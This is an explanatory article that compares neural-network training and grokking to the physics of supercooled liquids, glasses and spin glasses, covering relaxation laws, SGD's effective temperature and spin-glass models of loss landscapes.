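# Glass physics as a model of neural-network training: quenching, memorisation and slow relaxation

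## What are a quench, a glass and grokking?

Physicists have compared training a neural network to suddenly cooling a liquid. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the program reproduces a set of examples. When a liquid cools too fast, its molecules stop moving past one another before they can form an orderly crystal. The resulting solid, called a glass, keeps changing very slowly. Much of the interest in the comparison comes from grokking, in which some small networks answer all their training examples correctly early on but get new examples right only much later, sometimes after a thousand times more training.

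### Cooling a liquid

At any fixed temperature a material has an equilibrium state, the one that dominates given unlimited time. Low energy favours a state, and so does a large number of microscopic arrangements, because random thermal motion is more likely to land in a large set than in a small one. The Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of the number of arrangements, or of their volume where positions vary continuously. Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, illustrates the effect of this number with a box of 100 coins. Only one arrangement has all heads, while about 10²⁹ have fifty heads and fifty tails, so a shaken box ends up mixed.

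The free energy of a state is E − TS, where E is its energy, T is the temperature and S is its entropy. The equilibrium state is the one with the lowest free energy. Entropy matters more at high T, so a substance is liquid above its melting point and crystalline below it. Freezing is a first-order transition, meaning an abrupt change between two states that can coexist and are separated by a free-energy barrier.

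Because of the barrier, a liquid just below its melting point does not freeze at once. The crystal has to start as a small cluster, and the cluster's surface costs free energy. Cavagna (2009), in *Supercooled Liquids for Pedestrians*, gives the change in free energy for a cluster of radius R, leaving out geometric factors, as

ΔG(R) = σR² − δg R³

Here σ is the free energy per unit area of the cluster's surface, and δg is the drop in free energy per unit volume when the liquid becomes crystal. For small R the surface term dominates and the cluster melts. Beyond a critical radius, proportional to σ/δg, further growth lowers the free energy and the crystal spreads. The free-energy barrier to reaching that radius has a height proportional to σ³/δg². At the melting point δg is zero and the barrier is infinite. Below the melting point δg grows roughly in proportion to the distance from it, so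 doubling that distance cuts the barrier to about a quarter.

Nucleation is the appearance of a large enough cluster. Until it happens, the liquid is in a metastable state, which is a long-lived state other than equilibrium that the system can leave only by crossing a barrier. Diamond is also metastable, since graphite is the stable form of carbon under ordinary conditions.

The average wait for a crystal to nucleate is shortest in a range of temperatures between absolute zero and the melting point. Near the melting point the barrier to nucleation is too high, and near absolute zero thermal fluctuations are too weak to cross even a low one. A liquid that cools slowly through the intermediate range will freeze. One that cools through it faster than a critical rate stays liquid below its freezing point and is called a supercooled liquid.

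As the liquid cools further, its relaxation time, the time it needs to lose memory of its current arrangement, rises steeply. Once this exceeds the time the experimenter allows, the liquid falls out of equilibrium and becomes a glass. A quench is cooling too fast for the material to stay in equilibrium.

Cavagna distinguishes firmly between supercooled liquids and glasses, though neither has crystallised. In a supercooled liquid, the molecules rearrange many times during the experiment, every measurement gives steady results, and only the barrier to nucleation prevents crystallisation. In a glass, the molecules have not had time to rearrange. A neural network that barely changes for a long time may likewise be stuck behind a barrier, or it may be moving too slowly for the change to show.

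### Why the relaxation time grows

Near the melting point, a typical liquid relaxes in a few picoseconds (a picosecond is 10⁻¹² seconds). At the glass transition temperature, T_g, relaxation takes about 100 seconds. *Theoretical perspective on the glass transition and amorphous materials* (Berthier and Biroli, 2010) puts the increase at fourteen orders of magnitude, over a temperature drop of only about a third of the melting temperature. Little else changes, and *Kinetically constrained models* (2024) points out that a single snapshot does not distinguish the liquid from the glass.

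The simplest account of the slowdown supposes that a few molecules must get over an energy barrier E in order to rearrange. Thermal kicks supply that much energy with a probability proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant, so the waiting time is

τ = τ₀ exp(E/kT)

with τ₀ a microscopic time of about a picosecond. This is the Arrhenius law. Halving the temperature doubles the exponent, wherever the halving starts. Silica, the main ingredient of window glass, follows the law fairly well, and physicists call such liquids "strong".

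Other liquids, the "fragile" ones, slow down faster than this. The Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann law describes many of them:

τ = τ₀ exp[D T₀ / (T − T₀)]

D is a constant of the material, and T₀ is a temperature at which the formula gives an infinite relaxation time. Here the effect of a halving depends on the starting point. Going from 3T₀ to 1.5T₀ shrinks the denominator from 2T₀ to half of T₀, so the exponent quadruples. Starting from 2T₀, a halving lands on T₀ itself and the formula blows up. Suppose that two liquids, one obeying each law, both have τ₀ of one picosecond and an exponent of 10 before the halving:

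| Law | Relaxation time at T = 3T₀ | Relaxation time at T = 1.5T₀ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arrhenius | 2 × 10⁻⁸ seconds | 5 × 10⁻⁴ seconds |
| Vogel–Fulcher–Tammann | 2 × 10⁻⁸ seconds | 2 × 10⁵ seconds (nearly three days) |

The Arrhenius liquid has slowed by a factor of about 22,000 and the fragile liquid by a factor of about 10¹³. In a real experiment, the fragile liquid would have become a glass well before its temperature had halved.

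T_g is a convention that depends on how long experimenters are willing to wait, but it is fairly insensitive to that choice. At T_g the ratio τ/τ₀ is about 10¹⁴, which for an Arrhenius liquid means an exponent of about 32. Waiting ten times longer lets an experimenter follow the liquid to an exponent of about 34.5, which lowers T_g by only 7 per cent.

It is much less clear whether anything special happens at T₀. For o-terphenyl, a standard fragile liquid, T_g is 246 kelvin and the fitted T₀ is about 202 kelvin, so the supposed divergence lies at a temperature where ordinary experiments cannot bring the liquid to equilibrium. Berthier and Biroli note that formulas with no divergence above absolute zero fit comparably well.

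The mechanism is also unsettled. Pica Ciamarra (2026), in *The Glass Transition*, writes the relaxation time in the Arrhenius form with a barrier E(T) that grows on cooling, and the main theories disagree about why it grows. In one theory, larger and larger regions must rearrange together as the number of available disordered arrangements falls. In another, small mobile spots set off motion nearby and become rarer as the temperature falls. Elastic theories attribute the growth to the stiffening of the surrounding material. All of them account reasonably well for the same relaxation data, so an analogy with glass physics provides well-measured behaviour without an agreed explanation for it.

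### Caging and ageing

To measure relaxation in more detail than a single relaxation time gives, physicists record where the particles are, wait a time t, and compute how closely the new arrangement resembles the old one. The correlation between the two arrangements starts at 1 and decays towards 0. In a hot liquid the decay is a simple exponential. Close to T_g it has two steps, a quick partial drop and, after a plateau, a much slower fall to zero. Cooling barely affects the quick drop but makes the plateau far longer.

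Cavagna interprets the plateau as caging. During the plateau, each particle rattles about in a space much smaller than the distance to its neighbours, which hold it there until a group of particles shifts together and the cage breaks up. Cavagna warns that this is closer to a description than an explanation, since particles have neighbours at every temperature. The plateau also appears in some idealised models where every particle interacts with every other and none has a position in space, so its cause there must lie in the space of all possible arrangements. Network weights have no positions in space either, so a plateau in training would have to have this more abstract kind of cause.

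Two-step relaxation appears above T_g, while the liquid is still in equilibrium, whereas ageing occurs in the glass. In equilibrium the correlation depends only on the interval t, but in a glass it also depends on the waiting time t_w between the quench and the start of the measurement. The correlation decays more slowly when the measurement starts a day after the quench than when it starts an hour after. Slow decay alone is not ageing, so establishing ageing requires measurements from at least two waiting times. Bulk quantities such as energy and volume can look almost constant as the glass ages.

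### Spin glasses, and two meanings of "quenched"

Much of the mathematics of glassy behaviour comes from the study of spin glasses, magnetic materials in which the atomic magnets, or spins, interact with random strengths and signs. In the standard model each spin sᵢ is +1 or −1 and the energy is −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, summed over interacting pairs. The coupling Jᵢⱼ favours equal spins if it is positive and opposite spins if it is negative. Three spins joined by two positive couplings and one negative coupling cannot satisfy all three couplings at once. In a large sample, such conflicts leave a great many arrangements with nearly the same low energy.

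A glass made from a liquid, which physicists call a structural glass, has no random couplings. Its molecules all obey the same force law, and the disorder lies in their positions, which can change. Berthier and Biroli also point out that the plateau's height grows continuously from zero below the transition in a spin glass, whereas in a structural glass it is already nonzero when the plateau first appears.

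Spin glasses and structural glasses, such as window glass, may also relax differently after a quench. *Relaxation of quenched structural glasses* (2026) reports simulations in which particles only move downhill in energy, from starting arrangements at various temperatures. In spin-glass theories where every spin interacts with every other, a characteristic starting temperature separates two regimes of behaviour. The simulated structural glasses showed no such temperature. A result about spin glasses therefore does not automatically hold for window glass, or the other way round, although Berthier and Biroli stress that the theoretical methods carry over well.

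A quench, as above, is a sudden cooling, but quenched disorder is randomness that stays fixed, like the couplings Jᵢⱼ. A spin glass has quenched disorder even when cooled over a year, while a suddenly cooled liquid has none. In machine learning, the training set is an uncontroversial example of quenched disorder, because it is a random selection of examples that stays fixed while the network changes. This does not imply that training involves a sudden cooling.

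Berthier and Biroli describe a similar case from computer science, where the task is to satisfy as many constraints as possible from a fixed random list. If we treat the number of violated constraints as an energy, searching for a solution means searching for a low-energy state, and some of these problems have a glass transition.

### How a network trains

Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called its weights, to reduce the loss, which measures the network's error on the training examples. When the network has to choose one answer from a list, the usual loss is the average of −ln p over the examples, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that gives 97 answers equal probability has a loss of about 4.6, and one that gives the correct answer 99 per cent probability has a loss of 0.01. Accuracy counts only how often the network's top choice is right,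 so it can reach 100 per cent while the loss can still fall a long way.

Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves every weight a little in the downhill direction:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of the step. The simulations of quenched glasses use the same downhill rule, with energy in place of loss. The gradient usually comes from a batch, a small random sample of the training examples, so it is a noisy estimate of the true gradient. Common variants such as Adam also adapt the step size for each weight.

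Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights during training. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 in addition to the usual update, so a weight that received no gradient would fall to about 37 per cent of its original value in a thousand steps. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures their overall size.

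Most modern networks are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit every training example exactly, even if the answers are random. Fitting the training set therefore proves little about whether a network has achieved the goal of generalisation, which is answering correctly on examples not used in training. Researchers keep such examples aside as a test or validation set. Good training accuracy with poor test accuracy is called memorisation.

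### The grokking experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where x/y means the number c between 0 and 96 for which c times y leaves the same remainder as x on division by 97. So 5/3 is 34, because 34 × 3 = 102 = 97 + 5. The full table has 9,312 entries. The researchers trained the network on half of them and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations they appeared in.

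The network was a transformer, the type behind today's language models. It was tiny, with about 400,000 weights, but that was still close to ninety for every training equation. Training accuracy became nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely rose above chance until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. The loss on the held-out equations, the usual measure of how badly a network is doing, rose from about step 100 until about step 100,000 and then fell.

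In this run the improvement was spread over several hundred thousand steps. Accounts of grokking often call the improvement sudden, and it does look sudden on a logarithmic axis. Power and colleagues used Adam with no weight decay for this run to show how late generalisation can begin. Most of their other experiments had a weight decay of 1.

The length of the delay depends strongly on the amount of data. On a second task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the training set held between 25 and 30 per cent of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. Over the whole five points, this compounds to a five- to eightfold increase. The time needed to fit the training examples hardly changed. With plenty of data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together and there was almost no grokking.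 The rule x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 never generalised within the allotted steps, even when 95 per cent of the table was available for training.

Among the training choices, weight decay had the largest effect, more than halving the data needed for the permutation task compared with most of the alternatives. Noise from small batches or from random numbers added to the weights also helped. The learning rate had to stay within a range whose upper end was about ten times its lower end.

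Other groups soon reproduced the effect. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, trained a transformer on modular addition. By step 1,000 it had memorised its training examples but had 10 per cent validation accuracy, and by step 20,000 it had generalised fully. In their toy models, whether the delay appeared depended on learning rates and weight decay. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking with images, language and molecules, where it does not normally occur, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks. Grokking therefore arises from certain combinations of data and training settings, and most ordinary training does not show it in so extreme a form.

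Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) proposed the analogy with glass in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*. They treat the network as a physical system in which the weights are the moving parts and the training loss is the energy. Early training lowers the loss very quickly, like the rapid cooling of a liquid. The memorising network corresponds to the resulting glass, which has low energy but is out of equilibrium. The network generalises later, as the glass slowly relaxes towards a more stable state with higher entropy, here meaning that a larger volume of possible weights shares the same loss and test accuracy. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group, describes this as "fast cooling" followed by "slow relaxation".

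## What plays the part of energy, temperature and cooling in training?

The glass account of grokking depends on correspondences that physicists had already drawn between glassy systems and training in general. *Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) gave most of them, and *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks* (Kerr Winter and Janssen, 2025) treated weight decay as an elastic force. Some of these correspondences are much closer than others.

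| In the physical system | In training | Where the match is loose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Loss | The researcher chooses the loss function |
| Positions of particles | Weights | Weights have no neighbours and no natural size |
| Fixed random couplings | Training set | Hardly at all |
| Very hot liquid | Random starting weights | The researcher chooses their scale |
| Heat bath | Gradient noise from small batches | Its strength varies with direction and position |
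| Elastic force | Weight decay | It often acts outside the loss |

### Energy, particles and springs

The training loss closely matches energy. A particle in a thick fluid moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope of the energy, and gradient descent follows the same rule in discrete steps.

The comparison between weights and particle positions is weaker. In a liquid, a particle's diameter gives a natural measure of how far it must move before the arrangement counts as new. Weights have no such natural scale, so Kerr Winter and Janssen had to choose one. In one set of measurements, they counted a weight as having moved once it shifted by a four-hundredth of the spread of the weights at the end of training. A smaller threshold would give a shorter relaxation time, so a network's relaxation time depends partly on this choice.

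The training set still acts as quenched disorder, but the random choice of batches changes at every step, so it acts as part of the heat bath.

Random starting weights correspond to a very hot system because energy has no influence on the arrangement of a system at infinite temperature, and the starting weights likewise don't depend on the training examples. But a gas at infinite temperature spreads out without limit unless it is in a container, and weights can in principle take any value. In practice, researchers draw the starting weights from a narrow distribution they choose. Zhang and colleagues had to put reflecting walls around the weights to keep the volume finite when they measured a network's entropy.

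Weight decay can also act as a container. Kerr Winter and Janssen add a term (λ/2)|W|² to the loss, where W stands for all the weights. This is the energy of a spring of stiffness λ that pulls each weight towards zero. In grokking experiments the match is looser, because Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that rescales the loss gradient for each weight but not the decay, so the combined pull is not in general the slope of any single energy function. They also count only the training loss as energy, although the decay is strong. At their settings for modular addition, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 230 steps.

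### A temperature from gradient noise

A liquid exchanges energy with its surroundings, which physicists call a heat bath. Langevin dynamics, the standard model of this exchange, combines motion towards lower energy with random kicks. The bath's temperature T sets the strength of the kicks, which is the same in every direction and at every position. After enough time, the probability of finding the liquid in an arrangement of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/T), in units where Boltzmann's constant is 1.

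Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the plain form of training with random batches, also combines downhill motion with randomness. To find out what temperature this randomness corresponds to, consider one direction in weight space near a minimum, where the loss is ½kx². Here x is the distance from the minimum and k is the curvature, which is large in a steep valley. The exact gradient is kx. Suppose that the gradients of single examples have variance s around this value. The average over a batch of B examples then has variance s/B, provided that the batch is a small part of the training set. With learning rate η, one step is

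x_new = x − η(kx + noise)

The step shrinks x by a factor of 1 − ηk and adds noise of variance η²s/B. If V is the variance of x, it becomes (1 − ηk)²V + η²s/B after the step. Once training has settled, V no longer changes, so

V = ηs / [Bk(2 − ηk)] ≈ ηs/(2Bk)

The approximation holds when ηk is much smaller than 2. In a heat bath, a valley of curvature k has V = T/k, which follows from putting ½kx² into exp(−E/T). Setting the two equal gives the effective temperature:

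T ≈ ηs/(2B)

Hence the common rule that temperature is proportional to learning rate divided by batch size. The rule leaves out s, which differs between directions. For the usual loss, −ln p, a standard result in statistics makes s equal to k when the network's probabilities match the true frequencies. Take a learning rate of 0.001, a batch of 100, and s equal to k:

| Curvature k | Effective temperature | Typical distance from the minimum | The same distance in a bath at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps to settle, about 1/(ηk) |
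| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0022 | 0.0022 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.0022 | 0.00022 | 10 |

The steep direction is a hundred times hotter than the shallow one, so no single temperature describes the network. The weights also stray equally far in both directions, whereas a real heat bath would confine them ten times more tightly in the steep one. The derivation also assumes that training has settled, but a direction with a curvature of 0.001 would take about a million steps to settle (last column), as long as the whole division experiment of Power and colleagues.

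If s is the same in every direction, there is a single temperature and each direction holds the same average loss, T/2, which physicists call equipartition. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, looked for a consequence of this in GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained the model at one learning rate, then lowered the rate to various final values over the last 1,000 steps. The final loss rose linearly with the final rate, except at the lowest rates. From the slope they estimated that about 5 million directions, 4 per cent of the total, are steep enough to hold this thermal loss. The estimate treats Adam as sign descent, a simpler method whose step size doesn't depend on the size of the gradient. For sign descent their formula makes T proportional to η√(s/B), so the dependence on batch size also changes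 with the optimiser. In the example above, the steep direction would be ten times hotter instead of a hundred.

Researchers also disagree on which quantity to treat as the temperature. *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025) uses the learning rate divided by the batch size, while noting that a network in training is out of equilibrium and that physicists usually study disordered systems at a given temperature. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists two other definitions, the average kinetic energy of the weights and the temperature at which the observed state has the lowest free energy. These definitions can differ. For example, a network drifting steadily without noise has positive kinetic energy, but the formula above gives it a temperature of zero.

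### Does SGD pass the tests for equilibrium?

A system in equilibrium obeys detailed balance, meaning that it passes from any arrangement A to any other arrangement B as often as it passes from B to A. A steady state can lack this property, just as the number of cars on a roundabout can stay constant while they all go round the same way.

Unequal temperatures make the weights circulate only if the directions of strong and weak noise don't line up with the steep and shallow directions of the valley. In a large network, nothing guarantees that they line up. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), SGD can settle into a state in which the weights keep circulating after the training loss has levelled off.

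Finite steps make training irreversible even without noise. Ziyin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms*, measure this by taking one step forwards and one step backwards. In a valley with ηk = 0.1, where η is the learning rate and k the curvature, the forward step takes x to 0.9x and the backward step takes 0.9x to 0.99x, not back to x. They show that, to leading order, gradient descent with finite steps behaves like smooth motion on a slightly different surface, L + (η/4)|∇L|², where L is the loss and ∇L its gradient. The extra term steers the weights towards places where the gradient is small.

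The fluctuation–dissipation relation is a further test of equilibrium, and it can serve as a thermometer. Push a weight with a small steady force f, and its average position in a valley of curvature k shifts by f/k. Without the push, a weight in a heat bath fluctuates with variance T/k. The shift per unit of force, divided by the variance, is therefore 1/T. The general relation covers pushes and fluctuations at different times:

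R(t, t′) = −(1/T) ∂C(t, t′)/∂t, for t later than t′

C is the correlation between the weights at times t′ and t, and R is the response at time t to a brief push at time t′. In equilibrium, every direction and every pair of times gives the same T. The network in the worked example is not in equilibrium, because its two directions give values of T that differ by a factor of 100.

Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, applied this thermometer to a single-layer network that sorts points into two overlapping clouds. When the network could not fit all its training examples, the temperature under SGD was the same over all time intervals. It rose with the learning rate and was highest at intermediate batch sizes. This does not contradict the 1/B rule, because their update sums the gradients in a batch instead of averaging them. In a variant of SGD where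 examples stay in the batch for a while, the temperature was lower over short intervals than over long ones, and the equilibrium relation failed.

For a network with more weights than examples, the relation can fail completely. Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, derived this for linear regression, in which the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. With fewer weights than examples, SGD obeys the relation. With α > 1 weights per example, a fraction (α − 1)/α of the effect of any push on the weights never decays, which is half when there are two weights per example. This happens because N examples can constrain at most N directions, and nothing restores the weights along the others. Li and Goldenfeld compare this persistent memory to superconductivity. Since the loss in linear regression has no separate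 valleys and no barriers, a violation of the relation is poor evidence of a glass. The result also assumes training without weight decay, which would give every direction a restoring force.

Tests on transformers also count against treating the learning rate as a temperature. Ziyin and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with Adam to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, and after 1,000 steps raised or lowered the learning rate fivefold. The higher rate gave smaller fluctuations in the updates, the opposite of what a higher temperature should do. In a simple linear model the higher rate gave larger fluctuations. They attribute the difference to the linear model having only one minimum, while a transformer can move to a flatter region where the gradients are smaller. They warn that calling the learning rate a temperature may be misleading, since it multiplies the downhill motion as well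 as the noise. The GPT-2 result seems to support the comparison with temperature, but Liu and colleagues measured the loss after a short final phase, which perhaps left the weights little time to move elsewhere.

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, sets a stricter standard. A source of noise counts as a temperature only if it is equally strong in all directions, does not depend on where the weights are, and leads to the exp(−E/T) distribution. Dong tested six ordinary training controls, including batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network at each step), and none qualified. Batch noise differed in strength by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had acquired the ability under study and those that had not, and dropout noise differed by a factor of 72. A temperature can still be measured independently using a definition specific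 to SGD, as Mignacco and Urbani showed, but this does not justify using the Arrhenius law, which assumes a proper heat bath.

Researchers can supply such a bath by adding a random number of variance 2ηT to every weight at each step. Replacing η²s/B with this variance in the derivation above gives V ≈ T/k in every direction, as thermal equilibrium requires. Kerr Winter and Janssen used this kind of noise, called Langevin noise, to measure relaxation because they considered the noise in SGD "highly unphysical".

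### The noise fades as the loss falls

At a minimum of the loss, the gradients of all the examples add up to zero. If the network is too small to fit every example, the individual gradients cancel but are not zero, so a random batch nearly always has a nonzero gradient. Once an overparameterised network fits every example exactly, every individual gradient is zero, so s in the formula goes to zero, and so does the temperature T.

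*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with circles on a sphere. Each circle divides the sphere in half, like the equator, and represents one training example, whose loss is zero anywhere on the circle. Two such circles always cross, so SGD comes to rest at a point where both losses are zero. Three circles generally have no common point, so their gradients keep conflicting and SGD never settles.

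They then trained a small and a large image classifier on 50,000 photographs at many fixed learning rates. They defined temperature as the change in loss per unit change in the entropy of the weights, which they could estimate only roughly. In the small network, the temperature stayed positive and rose with the learning rate. The large network behaved the same way at moderate learning rates, but at low ones its temperature decayed steadily towards zero during training. Even then, the noise faded more slowly than the exact gradient, with the gradients of single examples shrinking only about sixfold when the exact gradient shrank tenfold. With fewer photographs to fit, the two shrank at more similar rates.

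Mignacco and Urbani also found a temperature of zero once their network could fit every example, and they describe the process as self-annealing. In a memorising network trained with the loss −ln p, the gradient from a well-fitted example is roughly proportional to its loss, so s is roughly proportional to the loss squared. A thousandfold fall in the loss would then cut T by a factor of about a million, and the bath would almost disappear just when slow relaxation should begin according to the glass account.

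Zhang and colleagues used no heat bath at any stage of their main experiments. They trained with AdamW on the full batch, so every step used the whole training set and the gradient was exact. Two replicas with the same starting weights would follow the same path, apart from rounding errors. A finite learning rate can still keep the weights moving. Sign descent, for instance, ends up hopping back and forth across a minimum by about one step. This motion is not random, and its size depends on the optimiser's step and the shape of the valley.

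Grokking therefore does not need heat-like noise, although Power and colleagues found that noise helps. A physical glass without a heat bath is at absolute zero, so its particles slide to the bottom of the nearest energy valley and stop, as in simulations of quenched glasses where particles only move downhill. If a full-batch network keeps changing after it has memorised its examples, something other than heat must be moving it. The candidates are weight decay and the gradient that remains because the loss, −ln p, never quite reaches zero.

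### Two meanings of cooling

In a physical quench, the bath's temperature drops first and the material's energy falls afterwards, often slowly. Baity-Jesi and colleagues illustrate this with a standard spin-glass model whose dynamics become glassy below a temperature of about 0.61. The bath drops instantly from infinite temperature to 0.5 and stays there, while the energy slowly falls towards its final value. They compare random starting weights to the system at infinite temperature, and the start of training to the quench. On this view, memorisation and generalisation both happen during the relaxation after the quench.

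Zhang and colleagues treat the fall in the loss as cooling, and equate reaching a very low loss with cooling below the glass transition. In their account, relaxation begins only after memorisation.

In equilibrium the two meanings go together, because a lower temperature brings a lower energy. A glass is out of equilibrium, so its energy does not determine its temperature. A glass and a crystal of the same substance can have the same temperature but different energies. The memorising network is supposed to be in a glass-like state, so its low loss does not imply a low temperature.

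Zhang and colleagues could reply that physicists also define temperature for isolated systems, which have no bath, through 1/T = dS/dE, where S is the entropy at energy E. Near a minimum with N steep directions, the entropy at loss L is (N/2) ln L plus a constant, so T = 2L/N. With 100,000 steep directions, a loss of 0.01 corresponds to a temperature of 2 × 10⁻⁷. A low loss is then a low temperature by definition. But cooling then just means that the loss falls, so saying that rapid cooling trapped the network adds little to the observation that the loss fell quickly and generalisation came late.

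The comparison with a quench is easier to defend for small batches, because the gradient noise, which plays the part of temperature, fades as the loss falls. But here the falling energy lowers the temperature, whereas in a physical quench the experimenter lowers the temperature of the bath and the energy falls as a result. Training lacks this outside control, which glass physicists rely on in their experiments. They cool the same liquid at several rates and find that slower cooling leaves a glass of lower energy. They also plot relaxation time against temperature to tell an Arrhenius liquid from a fragile one. A full-batch grokking run has no bath temperature to plot. Its learning rate is no substitute for a cooling rate, because changing it alters the speed of every movement, even when it is lowered during training as the usual counterpart of annealing. A fair test would add Langevin noise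 to the weights, lower its temperature at several rates with the learning rate fixed, and check whether faster quenches lead to longer delays before the network generalises.

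## Is a neural network's loss landscape like that of a glass?

A loss landscape is the loss pictured as the height of a surface, with one horizontal direction for each weight. Training moves downhill on this surface. In the energy landscape of a glass, the number of valleys grows exponentially with the number of particles, and a system that slides into a high valley tends to stay there. If networks had such landscapes, ordinary training could get trapped in the same way.

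A critical point of a landscape is a point where the surface is level in every direction. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, gives the curvatures there, and the point's index is the number of independent directions in which the surface curves downwards. A local minimum has index 0, and a saddle point has a higher index.

### The spherical p-spin energy

The spin glass in question is the spherical p-spin model, in which every group of p spins interacts and a spin can take any real value. Its energy is

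H(σ) = N^(−(p−1)/2) Σ J(i₁,…,iₚ) σ(i₁) σ(i₂) ⋯ σ(iₚ)

where each index runs over all N spins. The couplings J are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The squares of the spins must add up to N, which places every arrangement on a sphere. With p = 3 and 100 spins there are a million couplings. Subag (2026), in *Geometry of spherical spin glasses*, treats such energies as the standard examples of smooth random functions in high dimensions, so their interest goes well beyond magnets.

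Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, worked out how many critical points this energy has at each height. At a critical point with energy uN, the Hessian is a random symmetric matrix with the same constant added to every curvature. The random part spreads the curvatures symmetrically around zero, out to ±2√(p(p−1)). The constant is −pu, so all the curvatures rise as the energy falls. At u = 0 about half the directions curve downwards. Essentially none do once −pu exceeds 2√(p(p−1)), which happens when u drops below −E∞, where

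E∞ = 2√((p−1)/p)

For p = 3, E∞ is 1.633 and the ground state, the lowest energy anywhere, is about −1.657N. When N is large, every critical point with only a few downhill directions has an energy between −1.633N and −1.657N, a band whose depth is 1.5 per cent of the ground-state energy. The bottom layer of the band contains only local minima. Saddles of index 1 appear in the next layer, saddles of index 2 in the one above, and so on. Above the band, a system always has a huge number of downhill directions.

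The expected number of local minima for p = 3 grows roughly as exp(0.0132N), and the number of critical points of all kinds as 2^(N/2). For 1,000 spins, that gives about half a million minima among 10¹⁵⁰ critical points. The barriers around the ground state grow in proportion to N, so the time to cross them grows exponentially. A downhill search should therefore stop near the top of the band and never find the ground state, but its energy would be only slightly higher than the ground state's.

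The case p = 2 is different. It has only 2N critical points, the eigenvectors of a random matrix, and no multitude of valleys.

### Turning a network into a spin glass

Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, proposed that large networks have the same kind of landscape. They considered networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive signals and replace negative ones with zero. An input value reaches the output along many paths. Each layer multiplies it by a weight, and the path contributes only if every unit along it is on. The output is therefore a sum over paths:

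output = Σ (input value) × (1 if the path is on, 0 if off) × (product of the weights on the path)

With p layers of weights, every term contains p weights, just as every term of the p-spin energy contains p spins. The inputs play the part of the couplings. To get from this resemblance to the p-spin energy itself, Choromanska and colleagues needed several assumptions:

| Assumption | Actual network |
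| --- | --- |
| Each path carries its own independent random input | All paths from one input carry the same value |
| Chance switches paths on and off | The inputs and weights determine which paths are on |
| Every path is equally likely to be on | Units differ in how often they are on |
| A small set of distinct weights can stand in for all of them | Roughly true in some tests |
| These distinct weights occur evenly throughout the network | Nothing enforces this |
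| The squares of the weights have a fixed sum | The weight norm changes during training |

They had some evidence for the fourth assumption, because a small network's accuracy fell by less than 2.5 per cent when they allowed its weights only three values. But they acknowledged that the connection relied on "a number of possibly unrealistic assumptions", and Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked whether anyone could remove some of them. According to Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, the unrealistic ones are that the inputs on different paths are independent of each other and that the switching is independent of the inputs.

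In a network with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 500 and 300 units, and ten outputs, about 118 million paths (784 × 500 × 300) lead to each output. The spin-glass version distorts this network by replacing the 784 pixel values with 118 million unrelated random numbers.

Kawaguchi also points out that the simplified loss does not depend on the correct answers. Replacing every training label with a random one would leave the landscape unchanged. Because the landscape contains no rule to learn, it cannot be used to distinguish memorisation from generalisation. This limits its use for studying grokking, even if the other assumptions were harmless.

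Kawaguchi discarded most of the spin-glass derivation's assumptions, kept the random switching of paths, and proved that every local minimum of the resulting loss is global. That would make the landscape simpler than a glass, with no poor local minima. The remaining assumption matters, however. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (2018) proves, under weak assumptions about the data, that networks with nonlinear units can have local minima that are not global. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extended the spin-glass derivation to networks with shortcut connections. Baskerville, Keating and colleagues extended it to units other than ReLUs in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (2020) and concluded that the model has both strengths and weaknesses.

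### What the simulations found

Choromanska and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on shrunken images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The final test losses varied less among large networks than among small ones. Spin-glass simulations showed the same narrowing as the number of spins grew. The correlation between training and test loss also fell, from 0.76 at 25 units to 0.41 at 500, so searching for the lowest training loss would bring little benefit.

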